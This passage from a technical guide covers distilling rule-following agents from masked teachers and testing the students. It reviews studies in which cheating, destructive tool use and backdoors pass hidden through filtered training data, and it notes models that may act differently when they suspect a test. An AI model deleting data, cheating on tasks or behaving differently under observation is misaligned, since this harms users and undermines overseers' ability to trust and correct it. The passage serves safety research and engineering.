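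The researchers then trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. In every model, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it. Because the effect carried over to models that had not written the answers, Azarbal and colleagues conclude that it did not come only from shared weights.

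Cheating answers that the judge missed are unlikely to explain the effect, because it also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. But both versions use the same coding problems, and the researchers did not train a student on the programs without the reasoning, which would show how much the reasoning matters.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

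Cloud and colleagues removed all meaningful text from the training examples. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and describes the procedure. The researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, for instance, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out every answer that contains anything besides numbers and train the student on the rest, without the prompt. Afterwards, the student often names cats as its favourite animal.

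*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. In those experiments, the preference passed only between models that shared a base model or behaved very similarly.

Later studies reach different conclusions about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends heavily on the prompt. With one adapter size, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

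A student that shows no sign of a preference may still have it. Vo and colleagues trained a chain of ten students, each on numbers generated by the previous model, starting with a teacher that preferred owls. With the usual system prompt, the tenth student mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers. Without that prompt, it never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted on every question in the direction that the preference had produced in the teachers.

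Researchers also disagree about whether the models must share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass three animal preferences between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, and failed in both directions. But Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between unrelated models, and they also found transfer when they trained all the weights. Their main experiments used Pythia, a family of small models that exists in versions with different starting weights and training orders. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student, and the typical size of the increase in those cases:

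| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

These students copied the teacher's numbers. When students instead wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, unrelated starting weights protected them much less. In that set-up, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. *On-policy* training therefore does not prevent this kind of inheritance. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful tendencies can also pass to a student this way.

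One of Tang and colleagues' tests resembles using a masked teacher. They removed 43 animal-name tokens from both models' options before computing the probabilities. This greatly reduced the transfer between copies of the same model but did not stop it. Almost nothing transferred from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. A real mask might reduce transfer more, because it would give the student a target probability of zero for the forbidden tokens. In this test, the student received no signal about them.

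### An agent that learned to delete

A liking for bears is harmless and breaks no rule. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a more dangerous tendency in agents that call tools. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks that called for deleting something, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then produced 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as writing reports, and they filtered out every plan that included a destructive tool or a word like "remove" or "wipe". The student trained on the remaining plans.

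In the test tasks, the agent faced an ambiguous situation, such as a suspicious file, and could either destroy something or do something milder, such as archive it. In a second test, the agent could investigate before acting, and its tool calls took effect in a simulated system.

| Agent (8 billion parameters) | Destructive first choice, single decision | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
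| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Distillation alone can make an agent act too quickly, as it did with the students of the two harmless teachers, but this largely stopped mattering when the agent could investigate first. The deleting teacher's students remained far more destructive. The share of trials with a destructive first choice varied widely across training runs (8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%).

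It is unclear how the tendency got through the filter. The filtered plans used tools that were, if anything, less risky than those used by the teacher trained on reversible actions, so copying them should have made the student more cautious. The filter itself may have left a pattern in the remaining plans, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the other teachers'. But the effect also appeared in larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans. A language model that checked the remaining plans for destructive intent removed one in 1,200, and the students were no safer afterwards.

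The students mostly respected explicit prohibitions. When the prompt forbade destruction, they acted destructively in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every test, with one exception at 14.1%. They mainly inherited a default for unclear cases. These results are less reassuring for a student that must recognise forbidden actions without a written rule, like the on-device agents in the previous section.

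### A student that starts from nothing

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* gives evidence to the contrary. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied how to remove an ability from a language model so that the ability does not quickly return. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second one on English only. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages.

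Both students ended up with nearly the same outputs as their teacher. The researchers then trained them on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had learned Korean before distillation relearned it quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. An arithmetic experiment, where the unwanted ability was multiplication and division, gave the same result. Matching a teacher without the unwanted ability almost perfectly had therefore only suppressed that ability in the students that already had it.

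Distilling into a student with random weights also helped when the teacher's unwanted ability was only suppressed. The researchers used three standard methods to make a model perform badly at the unwanted task, then distilled it into such a student. These students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers. The benefit was smallest for an arithmetic teacher that still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems, compared with 1.3% for the best-suppressed teacher.

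Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original network to erase. A higher $\alpha$ made the ability harder to recover but required more training. The strongest setting was as durable as retraining on clean data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. On a larger model with knowledge relevant to weapons, the method also slowed relearning, but it reduced general knowledge scores by nearly 5% and had no clear advantage over other methods.

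These experiments concern abilities, but most rules for agents do not forbid an ability. The delivery robot must be able to drive forward, but it must not do so at the stairs. Still, a fresh student trained without any examples of taking the stairs has no records from which to learn that they save a minute.

### Why the results differ

Hidden transfer was strongest between copies of the same model, and Lee and colleagues' fresh students shared no weights with their teachers. A fresh student may also be less susceptible to it. When Tang and colleagues used students from 2,000 steps into a 143,000-step pretraining run, the students picked up almost none of the teacher's preference. Longer training could change that, since a student eventually has to become a capable model.

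The effect of training also depends on the student's existing tendency to cheat. The same honest answers raised cheating in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1. Training seems to have moved each model toward the tendency in the examples, which was higher than GPT-4o's and lower than GPT-4.1's. An imperfect teacher can therefore make a student better or worse, depending on how the student behaved before training.

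The examples also differ in whether they show what to do under temptation. The animal and deletion students never trained on a tempting situation. Lee and colleagues' students did, because they copied the teacher's suppressed responses to the Korean text. Distillation from a masked teacher is similar if the records include the landing. But training on tempting situations doesn't guarantee that the student will resist them. Every problem in the cheating experiment offered a chance to cheat, and the reasoning apparently influenced the student more than 146 honest answers did.

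### Choosing the teacher, the student and the records

The best teacher puts little probability on forbidden actions even before masking. Engineers can check this by measuring its forbidden mass, as in the teacher checklist. A teacher trained under the mask from the start is safer than one that first learned to gain reward by breaking the rule, because it has never been rewarded for a violation. The teacher's origin also matters. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* that a compromised teacher can pass hidden behaviour to a clean student that looks safer on ordinary tests.

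For a small policy such as the robot's, starting the student from random weights costs little and avoids most of the known risk. Most developers can't afford to do this with a language model. They can instead start from a clean model unrelated to the teacher, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen student of a Llama teacher chose destructive actions in 25.5% of trials after training, up from 16.2% before, although one of the three runs fell to 3.6%.

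A frozen copy of the student with a mask added is also a reasonable teacher. The two networks are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero and the student has no new tendencies to inherit. However, the student keeps any bad tendencies it already had, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that later training could bring back suppressed ones.

If the student can do its job without written reasoning, copying the actions alone is safer. Otherwise, engineers should judge the reasoning as well as the final action. They can keep explanations of why the rule applies, as in deliberative alignment, and discard plans for getting around it. They should also avoid generating examples with a prompt that encourages the forbidden behaviour, even if they filter the results. Copying all of the teacher's probabilities gives a less noisy signal, but it also transferred preferences more reliably in Tang and colleagues'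 experiments, so copying only the chosen actions may be better when the teacher's origin is uncertain.

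## Testing the student without its mask

A student can pick up tendencies that its training records don't show, so engineers have to watch it act without a mask before they rely on it. They can do this in the following order:

1. Run the student in simulation, or somewhere a person can undo its actions, with a mask that records forbidden choices but does not block them.
2. Calculate how often the student breaks the rule, how well it does its job, and how often it avoids actions that the rule permits.
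3. Repeat the runs on deliberately difficult cases.
4. Estimate the rate of failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary runs.
5. Look for patterns in the failures to find their cause.

Measuring how closely the student resembles its teacher cannot replace testing it without the mask, because a student may match the gist of its teacher's answers and still leave out a refusal. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained language-model students on their teachers' answers. For one student, the average similarity in meaning rose from 0.788 to 0.862, but a judge model could still pick out the teacher's answer 8 percentage points more often than chance. The differences were clearest in a few kinds of request, such as those about formatting or technical subjects.

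### Recording without blocking

At each decision, the test program computes the mask and stores the student's action probabilities, the chosen action and whether the mask would have blocked it. It then carries out the action even if it is forbidden, so a delivery robot that drives at the simulated stairs falls. For a language-model agent, engineers can connect the tools to test data so that a forbidden refund changes only a dummy account.

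The recording mask should use the simulator's exact facts. If it used the robot's camera, it could misclassify the landing as a corridor, just as the student does, and fail to record the violation.

On a real staircase, the engineers can stop the robot when it first chooses a forbidden action, before it carries the action out. Until then, the delivery runs as it would without a mask. The share of deliveries stopped this way therefore measures the violation rate per episode, but not how many more violations would have followed.

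### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Forbidden mass | Total probability of forbidden actions at each decision: the average, the highest values, and the share above 1% |
| Violation rate per decision | Forbidden choices divided by all decisions |
| Violation rate per episode | Episodes with at least one forbidden choice divided by all episodes |
| Task performance | Reward or completed tasks, compared with the masked teacher |
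| Refusals of permitted actions | Share of permitted requests the agent refuses, or of permitted situations in which the robot avoids the teacher's preferred action |

If the student chooses from a short list of actions, its forbidden mass reveals a risk before any violation occurs. Engineers can even measure the risk with the mask switched on. The chance that the same student would finish an episode without a violation if it had no mask is

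$$P(\text{no violation}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{masked runs}}\Big[\prod_t (1-m_t)\Big]$$

where $m_t$ is the forbidden mass at decision $t$. The formula works because the mask's rescaling divides each permitted action's probability by $1-m_t$, and the product reverses this.

For example, the robot might make 1,000 masked deliveries of 200 decisions each. In 990 of them, the forbidden mass adds up to 0.0001 over the delivery. In the other 10, the robot passes a dimly lit landing and has a forbidden mass of 0.3 at one decision. Without the mask, it would break the rule in about 0.31% of deliveries, and nearly all of this risk comes from those 10. The average forbidden mass per decision is only 0.000015, so engineers should also look at the highest values.

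The formula applies to a student that samples its actions. If the student always takes its most probable action, the engineers should count the decisions in which that action is forbidden. A language-model agent can produce too many rule-breaking texts for the engineers to add up their probabilities, so they have to sample many responses and check them for violations.

The engineers can compare task performance fairly by giving the masked teacher and the unmasked student the same starting positions and random events. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a reliability benchmark for agents, replays the same faults for each version of its interface and analyses the pairs of runs in which only one version caused damage. The equivalent for the robot would be the deliveries that only the teacher or only the student completed.

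Responses without a usable action should be counted separately. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) excluded trials in which its judge could not tell which vendor the agent had recommended. An agent that names no vendor has not complied, so the reported compliance rates are upper limits.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the student has a 0.0001 chance of breaking the rule at each decision. If the decisions are independent, its chance of at least one violation in an episode of 200 decisions is

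$$1-(1-0.0001)^{200} = 0.0198$$

or about 2%. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would break the rule in about two of them.

A good student may have no violations at all during a test, but its true rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ clean independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

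This is the upper 95% confidence limit. If the true rate were higher, the student would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a violation.

| Clean independent trials | Upper 95% limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 192 | 1.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a rate is below 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics, which dates to a 1983 paper, to published safety tests. A common test set has 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, its true rate of harmful answers could easily be 0.001 or 0.0005, because a clean result is 77% as likely at 0.001 as at 0.0005.

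Tian and colleagues' teacher had no violations in a test of 192 episodes. In a larger test with the model's recommended sampling settings, it had violations in 17 of 1,536 episodes, or 1.1%. The settings may explain the difference, but 192 episodes were too few to rule out a 1.1% violation rate even without any violations.

Measured rates of task completion and refusal also need a margin of error. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for agents, allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose an agent must complete at least 85% of its tasks and completes 45 out of 50. The 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Because that range includes 85%, the result is inconclusive, and the engineers need more trials to decide between pass and fail.

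### Correlated trials

The $3/n$ limit assumes independent trials, but decisions within an episode are often related. For example, if the robot's camera is dirty, it probably stays dirty for the whole delivery.

Suppose the engineers record 150 deliveries of 200 decisions each without a violation. If they treat these as 30,000 independent decisions, they will conclude that the violation rate is below 0.0001 per decision. But a student whose camera is dirty in 2% of deliveries, and which breaks the rule at every decision in those deliveries, has a 5% chance of passing this test. Its violation rate is 2% per decision, 200 times the supposed limit. The limit per delivery, 3/150 or 2%, is still valid as long as the deliveries are independent.

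Episodes can also be related, for example if they take place in the same building. Tian and colleagues ran 192 episodes of each kind in 24 groups and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole groups. For Qwen3.5-4B, a look-alike raised the violation rate by 29 percentage points, with an interval of 14 to 46 points. Treating all the episodes as independent would have given an interval of about 23 to 36 points, which is much too narrow.

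### Repeated requests and unlike cases

Each repeated request gives the student another chance to make a mistake. How much this raises the risk depends on whether all items are equally risky. If the student releases item $u$ with probability $p_u$ per request, the average chance that it releases an item at least once in $N$ independent requests is

$$P_N = \mathbb{E}_u\big[1-(1-p_u)^N\big]$$

Suppose the student wrongly releases 5% of restricted files on the first request. If each request for any file carries an independent 5% risk, ten requests for the same file raise the chance of its release to about 40%. If the student instead always releases one file in 20 and never releases the others, repeating a request makes no difference. A test that reports only the average release rate cannot distinguish between these two cases.

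Most real agents are somewhere in between. After a look-alike, Qwen3.5-4B released 30% of restricted items on a single request. That rate implies a 97% chance of at least one release in ten requests for different items. But when Tian and colleagues repeated each request ten times on a new set of items, the agent released only 45% of them.

Some violations take several steps, such as finding a protected file, changing its label and then deleting it. The risk then also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous four-step task and a test in which the agent fails all ten attempts at each step. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in deployment with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is no more than 1%. The test supports at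 least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

These figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. A hidden common cause can break this assumption. Suppose two steps each succeed 1% of the time. If they are independent, the agent completes both in 0.01% of cases. But if both succeed exactly when the agent has an outdated prompt, it completes both in 1% of cases.

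### Choosing the cases

Engineers need two sets of test cases. An ordinary set should resemble actual use so that it can estimate the violation rate there. A difficult set should contain many situations where the student is likely to fail, so its violation rate will usually be much higher than the rate in actual use.

| Kind of case | Delivery robot | Refund agent with a $200 limit |
|---|---|---|
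| Edge of the rule | 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres from the stairs | Refunds of $199, $200 and $201 |
| Permitted look-alike | A striped carpet that resembles stairs | A $900 refund that a manager has approved |
| Rare situation | Stairs behind a door that is usually closed | Two partial refunds on one order |
| Changed surroundings | A new building, dim light or a wet floor | New wording, tool names or currency |
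| New rule | Do not enter rooms with a red sign | Do not refund gift cards |

Testing with new rules matters most for a student that reads its rules at run time, and the engineers should test several kinds. Tian and colleagues looked for the look-alike effect in seven models on new tasks. They found it in four models with timesheets, in two or three with maintenance orders, and in none with customer contracts, so testing only contracts would have missed the problem.

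The student should also choose its actions in the test as it will in use, with the same sampling settings if it samples. If it does sample, a second test using its most probable actions can show whether its mistakes are occasional or systematic. Written reasoning can also change a language model's results. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's release rate over ten requests after a look-alike fell from 75% to 42% with reasoning.

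Kaur also warns that a model may change its behaviour if it infers that it is being tested. Test requests should therefore look like real ones, with realistic names, records and amounts.

### Estimating rare failures

Ordinary testing takes many runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated four-legged robot failed at a rate of 3.58 per 10,000 runs. At that rate, engineers would need on average about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100.

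*Importance sampling* reduces this cost by testing risky situations more often than they occur in use, then giving each failure there less weight. If situation $s$ has probability $P(s)$ in use and $q(s)$ in the test, its weight is $P(s)/q(s)$. The estimated failure rate over $N$ runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,f_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise.

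Suppose the robot meets a dimly lit landing in 0.5% of real deliveries. The engineers run 2,000 simulated deliveries and include the landing in half of them:

| Kind of delivery | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dim landing | 0.5% | 50% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Without dim landing | 99.5% | 50% | 1.99 | 1,000 | 0 |

The estimate is $(30 \times 0.01)/2{,}000 = 0.00015$, or 1.5 violations per 10,000 deliveries. Engineers would need about 200,000 ordinary deliveries to see 30 violations at that rate.

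However, this estimate is precise only for the dim landing. Importance sampling is useful for measuring a known danger, but it can't show that there are no others. The 1,000 deliveries without a dim landing had no violations, but by the $3/n$ limit their violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, 20 times the total estimate. A single violation among them would have raised the estimate to 0.0011.

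The test should also include enough ordinary situations. If only 1% of the test deliveries had avoided the dim landing, each violation in those deliveries would have had a weight of 99.5. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) mixes ordinary situations into the test to keep the weights below a fixed limit. Uneven weights make a test less informative. When He and colleagues tested a real robot arm, their 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of about 12, and the 95% interval for their best system's failure rate ran from 1.3% to 6.6%.

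Engineers may not know which situations are risky, so He and colleagues trained a model to predict failures from earlier runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) shifted their tests toward the inputs that had caused failures in previous rounds. They studied language models on school-level maths problems and found that failures were often concentrated in particular inputs. In one type of problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than ordinary testing, but saved little or nothing when failures were more evenly spread.

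A student may also fail because it samples an unlikely response to an ordinary request. To estimate how often this happens, engineers can sample from a less safe version of the student and weight each response by how much less likely the real student is to produce it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that this weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences build up. If each ratio is 1.05, the weight after 200 tokens is about 17,000. In tests on small models with events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of their estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to compare two similar students. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) keeps the weights more stable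 by using the less safe version for only the first few tokens.

Another method, *splitting*, divides a rare failure into more common stages. Suppose the robot comes within three metres of the stairs in one delivery out of 20. From there, it comes within 1.5 metres in one run out of 20, and from that point it breaks the rule in one run out of 25. Multiplying these rates gives one violation in 10,000 deliveries, but estimating each rate takes only a few hundred runs. Each later stage must start from situations the student reached in the one before. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts splitting to the internal activity of language models, but the method's accuracy depends on how well a simplified model describes that activity.

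Engineers cannot avoid these tests by reweighting the teacher's records. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that reweighting requires records of every situation and action that the tested policy can reach. A masked teacher's records don't meet this requirement because they contain no violations.

### Finding the fault

The pattern of failures usually suggests what went wrong in training:

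| Sign | Likely fault | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low forbidden mass in the teacher's situations but high in the student's | Missing coverage | Train on labelled examples from the student's situations and see whether the mass falls |
| Violations mainly where permitted and forbidden situations look alike | Missing information | Train a student with the teacher's observations and see whether the violations stop |
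| Few violations but many refusals | Overcaution | Test permitted look-alikes and ordinary permitted cases separately |
| Low forbidden mass nearly everywhere, with violations only when sampling | Leftover probability | Use the most probable action and see whether the violations stop |
| High forbidden mass even on the training records | Too little training or too small a network | Train for longer, then try a larger network |
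| More reward than the teacher, but also more violations | Reward for breaking the rule | Compare the rewards of episodes with and without violations |
| Few violations under familiar rules but many under new ones | Knowledge of specific rules only | Train on more kinds of rule and test on others |

A student can have several faults at once. For example, a robot may never have visited a dim landing in training and may also be unable to see the stairs there.

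After engineers retrain the student on a failed case, they need new cases of the same kind to test whether it has learned more than that one example. They also have to restart their count of clean trials, because the retrained student is a different policy and may fail where the old one did not.

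## Choosing between a mask, a distilled student and both

If a correct check can run before every action, engineers should normally use it, whether or not they also distil a student. The choice is harder when the check is slow, lacks information or covers only part of the rule.

The four main options are a *hard mask*, a distilled student alone, a learned mask, and a distilled student behind a hard mask. A hard mask checks every action against the exact facts, and in this section the term includes programs that check tool calls.

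| | Hard mask | Student alone | Learned mask | Student behind a hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No forbidden actions, if the rule and the facts are right | None | None | Same as the hard mask |
| Cost per decision | One check | Nothing extra | One classifier or model call | One check |
| Information needed in use | Every fact the rule mentions | What the student observes | Enough to infer those facts | Every fact the rule mentions |
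| Changing the rule | Edit the check | Retrain, unless the student reads its rules | Retrain, unless the classifier reads the rules | Edit the check, then retrain the student |
| If the check fails | The agent stops, or acts on a network that may favour forbidden actions | There is no check | Mistakes look like ordinary decisions | The agent stops, or acts on a network that seldom chooses forbidden actions |
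| Task performance | Good if the agent trained with the mask | Often close to the teacher's | Lower when the classifier blocks useful actions | Probably good if the mask seldom has to act |

### Checking every tool call

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a hard mask for language-model agents. Their program, LeanGuard, intercepts each tool call and compares it with rules written in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. It allows the call only if

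$$\text{some permit holds} \;\wedge\; \text{every requirement holds} \;\wedge\; \text{no prohibition applies} \;\wedge\; \text{no error occurs}$$

For a refund agent, a permit could cover the refund tool, one requirement could limit the amount to $200, and another could be that the customer has confirmed. LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's records, so the agent cannot get a refund approved by claiming that the customer has agreed. If a record it needs is missing, LeanGuard rejects the call. Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent looked up an order before changing it. The researchers proved that the program's decisions match the logical meaning of the rules. The proofs are complete before the agent starts, so each check only evaluates the rules.

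Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each model attempted every task once without a check, once with a check that only refused forbidden calls, and once with a check that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

| | No check | Check, bare refusal | Check with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls carried out | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
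| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions later completed correctly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had given consent. The counts of zero follow from the design, because the rules that block calls also define violations.

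With feedback, task completion fell by 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), while bare refusals caused a significant loss (p = 0.007). The 1.8-point average combines a fall of 7.9 points in the shop tasks with slight rises in the other two groups. One of the shop rules was stricter than the benchmark's own policy, which may explain part of the fall in that group.

### What the written rules leave out

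LeanGuard's guarantee covers only what the written policy expresses. It holds only if the company's records are correct and every call with consequences passes through the check. The researchers used a language model to draft the rules from the benchmark's written policies, then corrected them by hand. The proofs would not reveal a rule that the researchers had forgotten or mistranslated.

A language model that judged the runs against the original policies found violations in 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and feedback, compared with 9.7% without a check. Some of these judgments were wrong because the judge could not see the records that LeanGuard used. Others concerned requirements missing from the Lean rules, such as a limit on a customer's total data top-ups.

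A check on tool calls also cannot stop an agent from writing something harmful in its reply. On a second benchmark, DTap, attacks that needed only a harmful reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the check and 30.2% with it. By contrast, the success rate of all direct attacks, many of which needed a tool call, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%.

### Using a learned mask

A learned mask is most useful when the rule exists only as text or the exact facts are unavailable. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter guard model to judge tool calls based on the policy, the request, the proposed call and the visible data. In the test, every forbidden call used a tool that the policy permitted in other circumstances, so the guard had to check details such as amounts and record owners.

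The table shows how often requests designed to cause a violation succeeded, and how often harmless requests failed because the agent refused them or the guard blocked a call. The untrained guard is the same model before training.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Untrained guard | 19.6% | 3.6% |
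| Trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Training more than halved the guard's misses but doubled the number of harmless requests it blocked. The researchers say engineers can use complete executable checks directly where these exist, but did not compare their guard with such checks.

Sankar and colleagues made a partial comparison by also running their customer-service tasks with ToolSafe, which uses a guard model. Forbidden calls took effect in 1.6% of runs with ToolSafe and 2.0% without a check, a difference that could be due to chance. ToolSafe completed 71.6% of tasks, slightly more than LeanGuard. The safety comparison favours LeanGuard because LeanGuard's own rules determined what counted as a violation.

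A learned check can even make an agent less safe. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) tested learned filters on an agent that moves deformable objects. Without a filter, 57.8% of runs were safe. A fixed filter trained in advance reduced this to 18.2%, while one that kept adapting to the current policy raised it to 80.2%. Engineers should therefore test a learned mask together with the agent it will control, and repeat the test after retraining either. The tests should also measure task performance, since even the better learned masks in the Craftax experiments reduced the return by up to 11%.

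### Training and running with the same filter

Removing a safety filter after training can expose weaknesses that it was hiding. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the same filter during both training and use. Their four-legged robots played a game in which each tried to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

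The researchers first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with the filter in the environment. For comparison, they trained other policies without the filter and tested them with and without it. The second game in the table has one attacker and one defender.

| Policy | Wins, equal roles | Safe games, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
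|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in training and use | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Training episodes end at a violation, no filter | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same policy, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Adaptive penalty, no filter | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Same policy, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training generally made the robots safer but not competitive. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the win rate of the policy in the second row by 22 points without improving its safety. This supports the earlier advice to train a teacher with the exclusion in place, which probably also applies to a student that will act behind a filter.

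Wu and colleagues explain that their policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections, while the other policies repeatedly propose unsafe actions. They do not report how often the filter acted, so their results support this explanation only indirectly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) gives more direct evidence from a simulated drifting car, where the filter corrected the policy heavily at first and less as training continued.

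A policy that needs its filter less often may still be unsafe without it. Wu and colleagues never tested their policy with the filter removed, and in the Snake experiment described earlier, agents trained with a shield won fewer games after it was removed. Keeping the filter avoids this risk, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that training with a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the best performance an agent can eventually reach.

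The real robot's small onboard computer could also run the policy and the filter together 50 times a second. But the filter was itself a trained network, so like any learned mask it lacks the guarantees of an exact one. At least one simulated game in ten still contained a violation.

### Putting a student behind a mask

If the mask never fails, distillation cannot make the agent any safer, because the mask already prevents every forbidden action. The student is still useful as a backup in case the mask fails, and it should need fewer corrections.

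Suppose the delivery robot's check fails to run in 1% of decisions at the top of the stairs, and the robot then acts without it. The network in the first staircase example drives forward with probability 0.48, so it would break the rule in 480 of every 100,000 decisions there. A distilled student with a forbidden mass of 0.001, used with the same check, would break it in 1 of every 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the student is no worse when the check is missing. If the student and the check depend on the same camera, they may fail together. If the check fails only in dim light, where the student has a forbidden mass of 0.3, the robot would break the rule in 30 of every 10,000 decisions. A backup should therefore use a different sensor where possible.

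When a check fails, it is usually safer to block the action, as LeanGuard does. A wheeled robot can then stop and wait for help, but a drone in flight cannot switch off its motors, so it needs a safe fallback manoeuvre. Engineers have to plan this response for every deployment that uses a check.

A mask can also cause problems for a student by taking it into states that its teacher never visited. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) recommends training robot policies on more varied ways of completing a task, so that they can continue after a filter intervenes. The type of filter also matters. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested a filter that slows a robot down without moving it off its planned path. The policies completed about 80% of tasks with or without this filter. In simulation, its success rate was 51% higher than that of a more common type of filter, which often pushed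 the robot into unfamiliar situations.

### Changing the rule

When a rule changes, editing a hard mask can take only minutes. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that a policy with the rule built in has to be constructed again, while a shield enforces the rule separately. For a distilled student, engineers also have to repeat the safety tests.

When a distilled student runs behind a mask, a stricter rule takes effect immediately, but a looser one may require retraining the student. If a company lowers its refund limit from $200 to $100, the student may keep proposing $150 refunds, but the mask blocks them. If the company raises the limit to $300, the mask allows a $250 refund, but the student may still refuse it until engineers retrain it.

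### When the rule may be wrong

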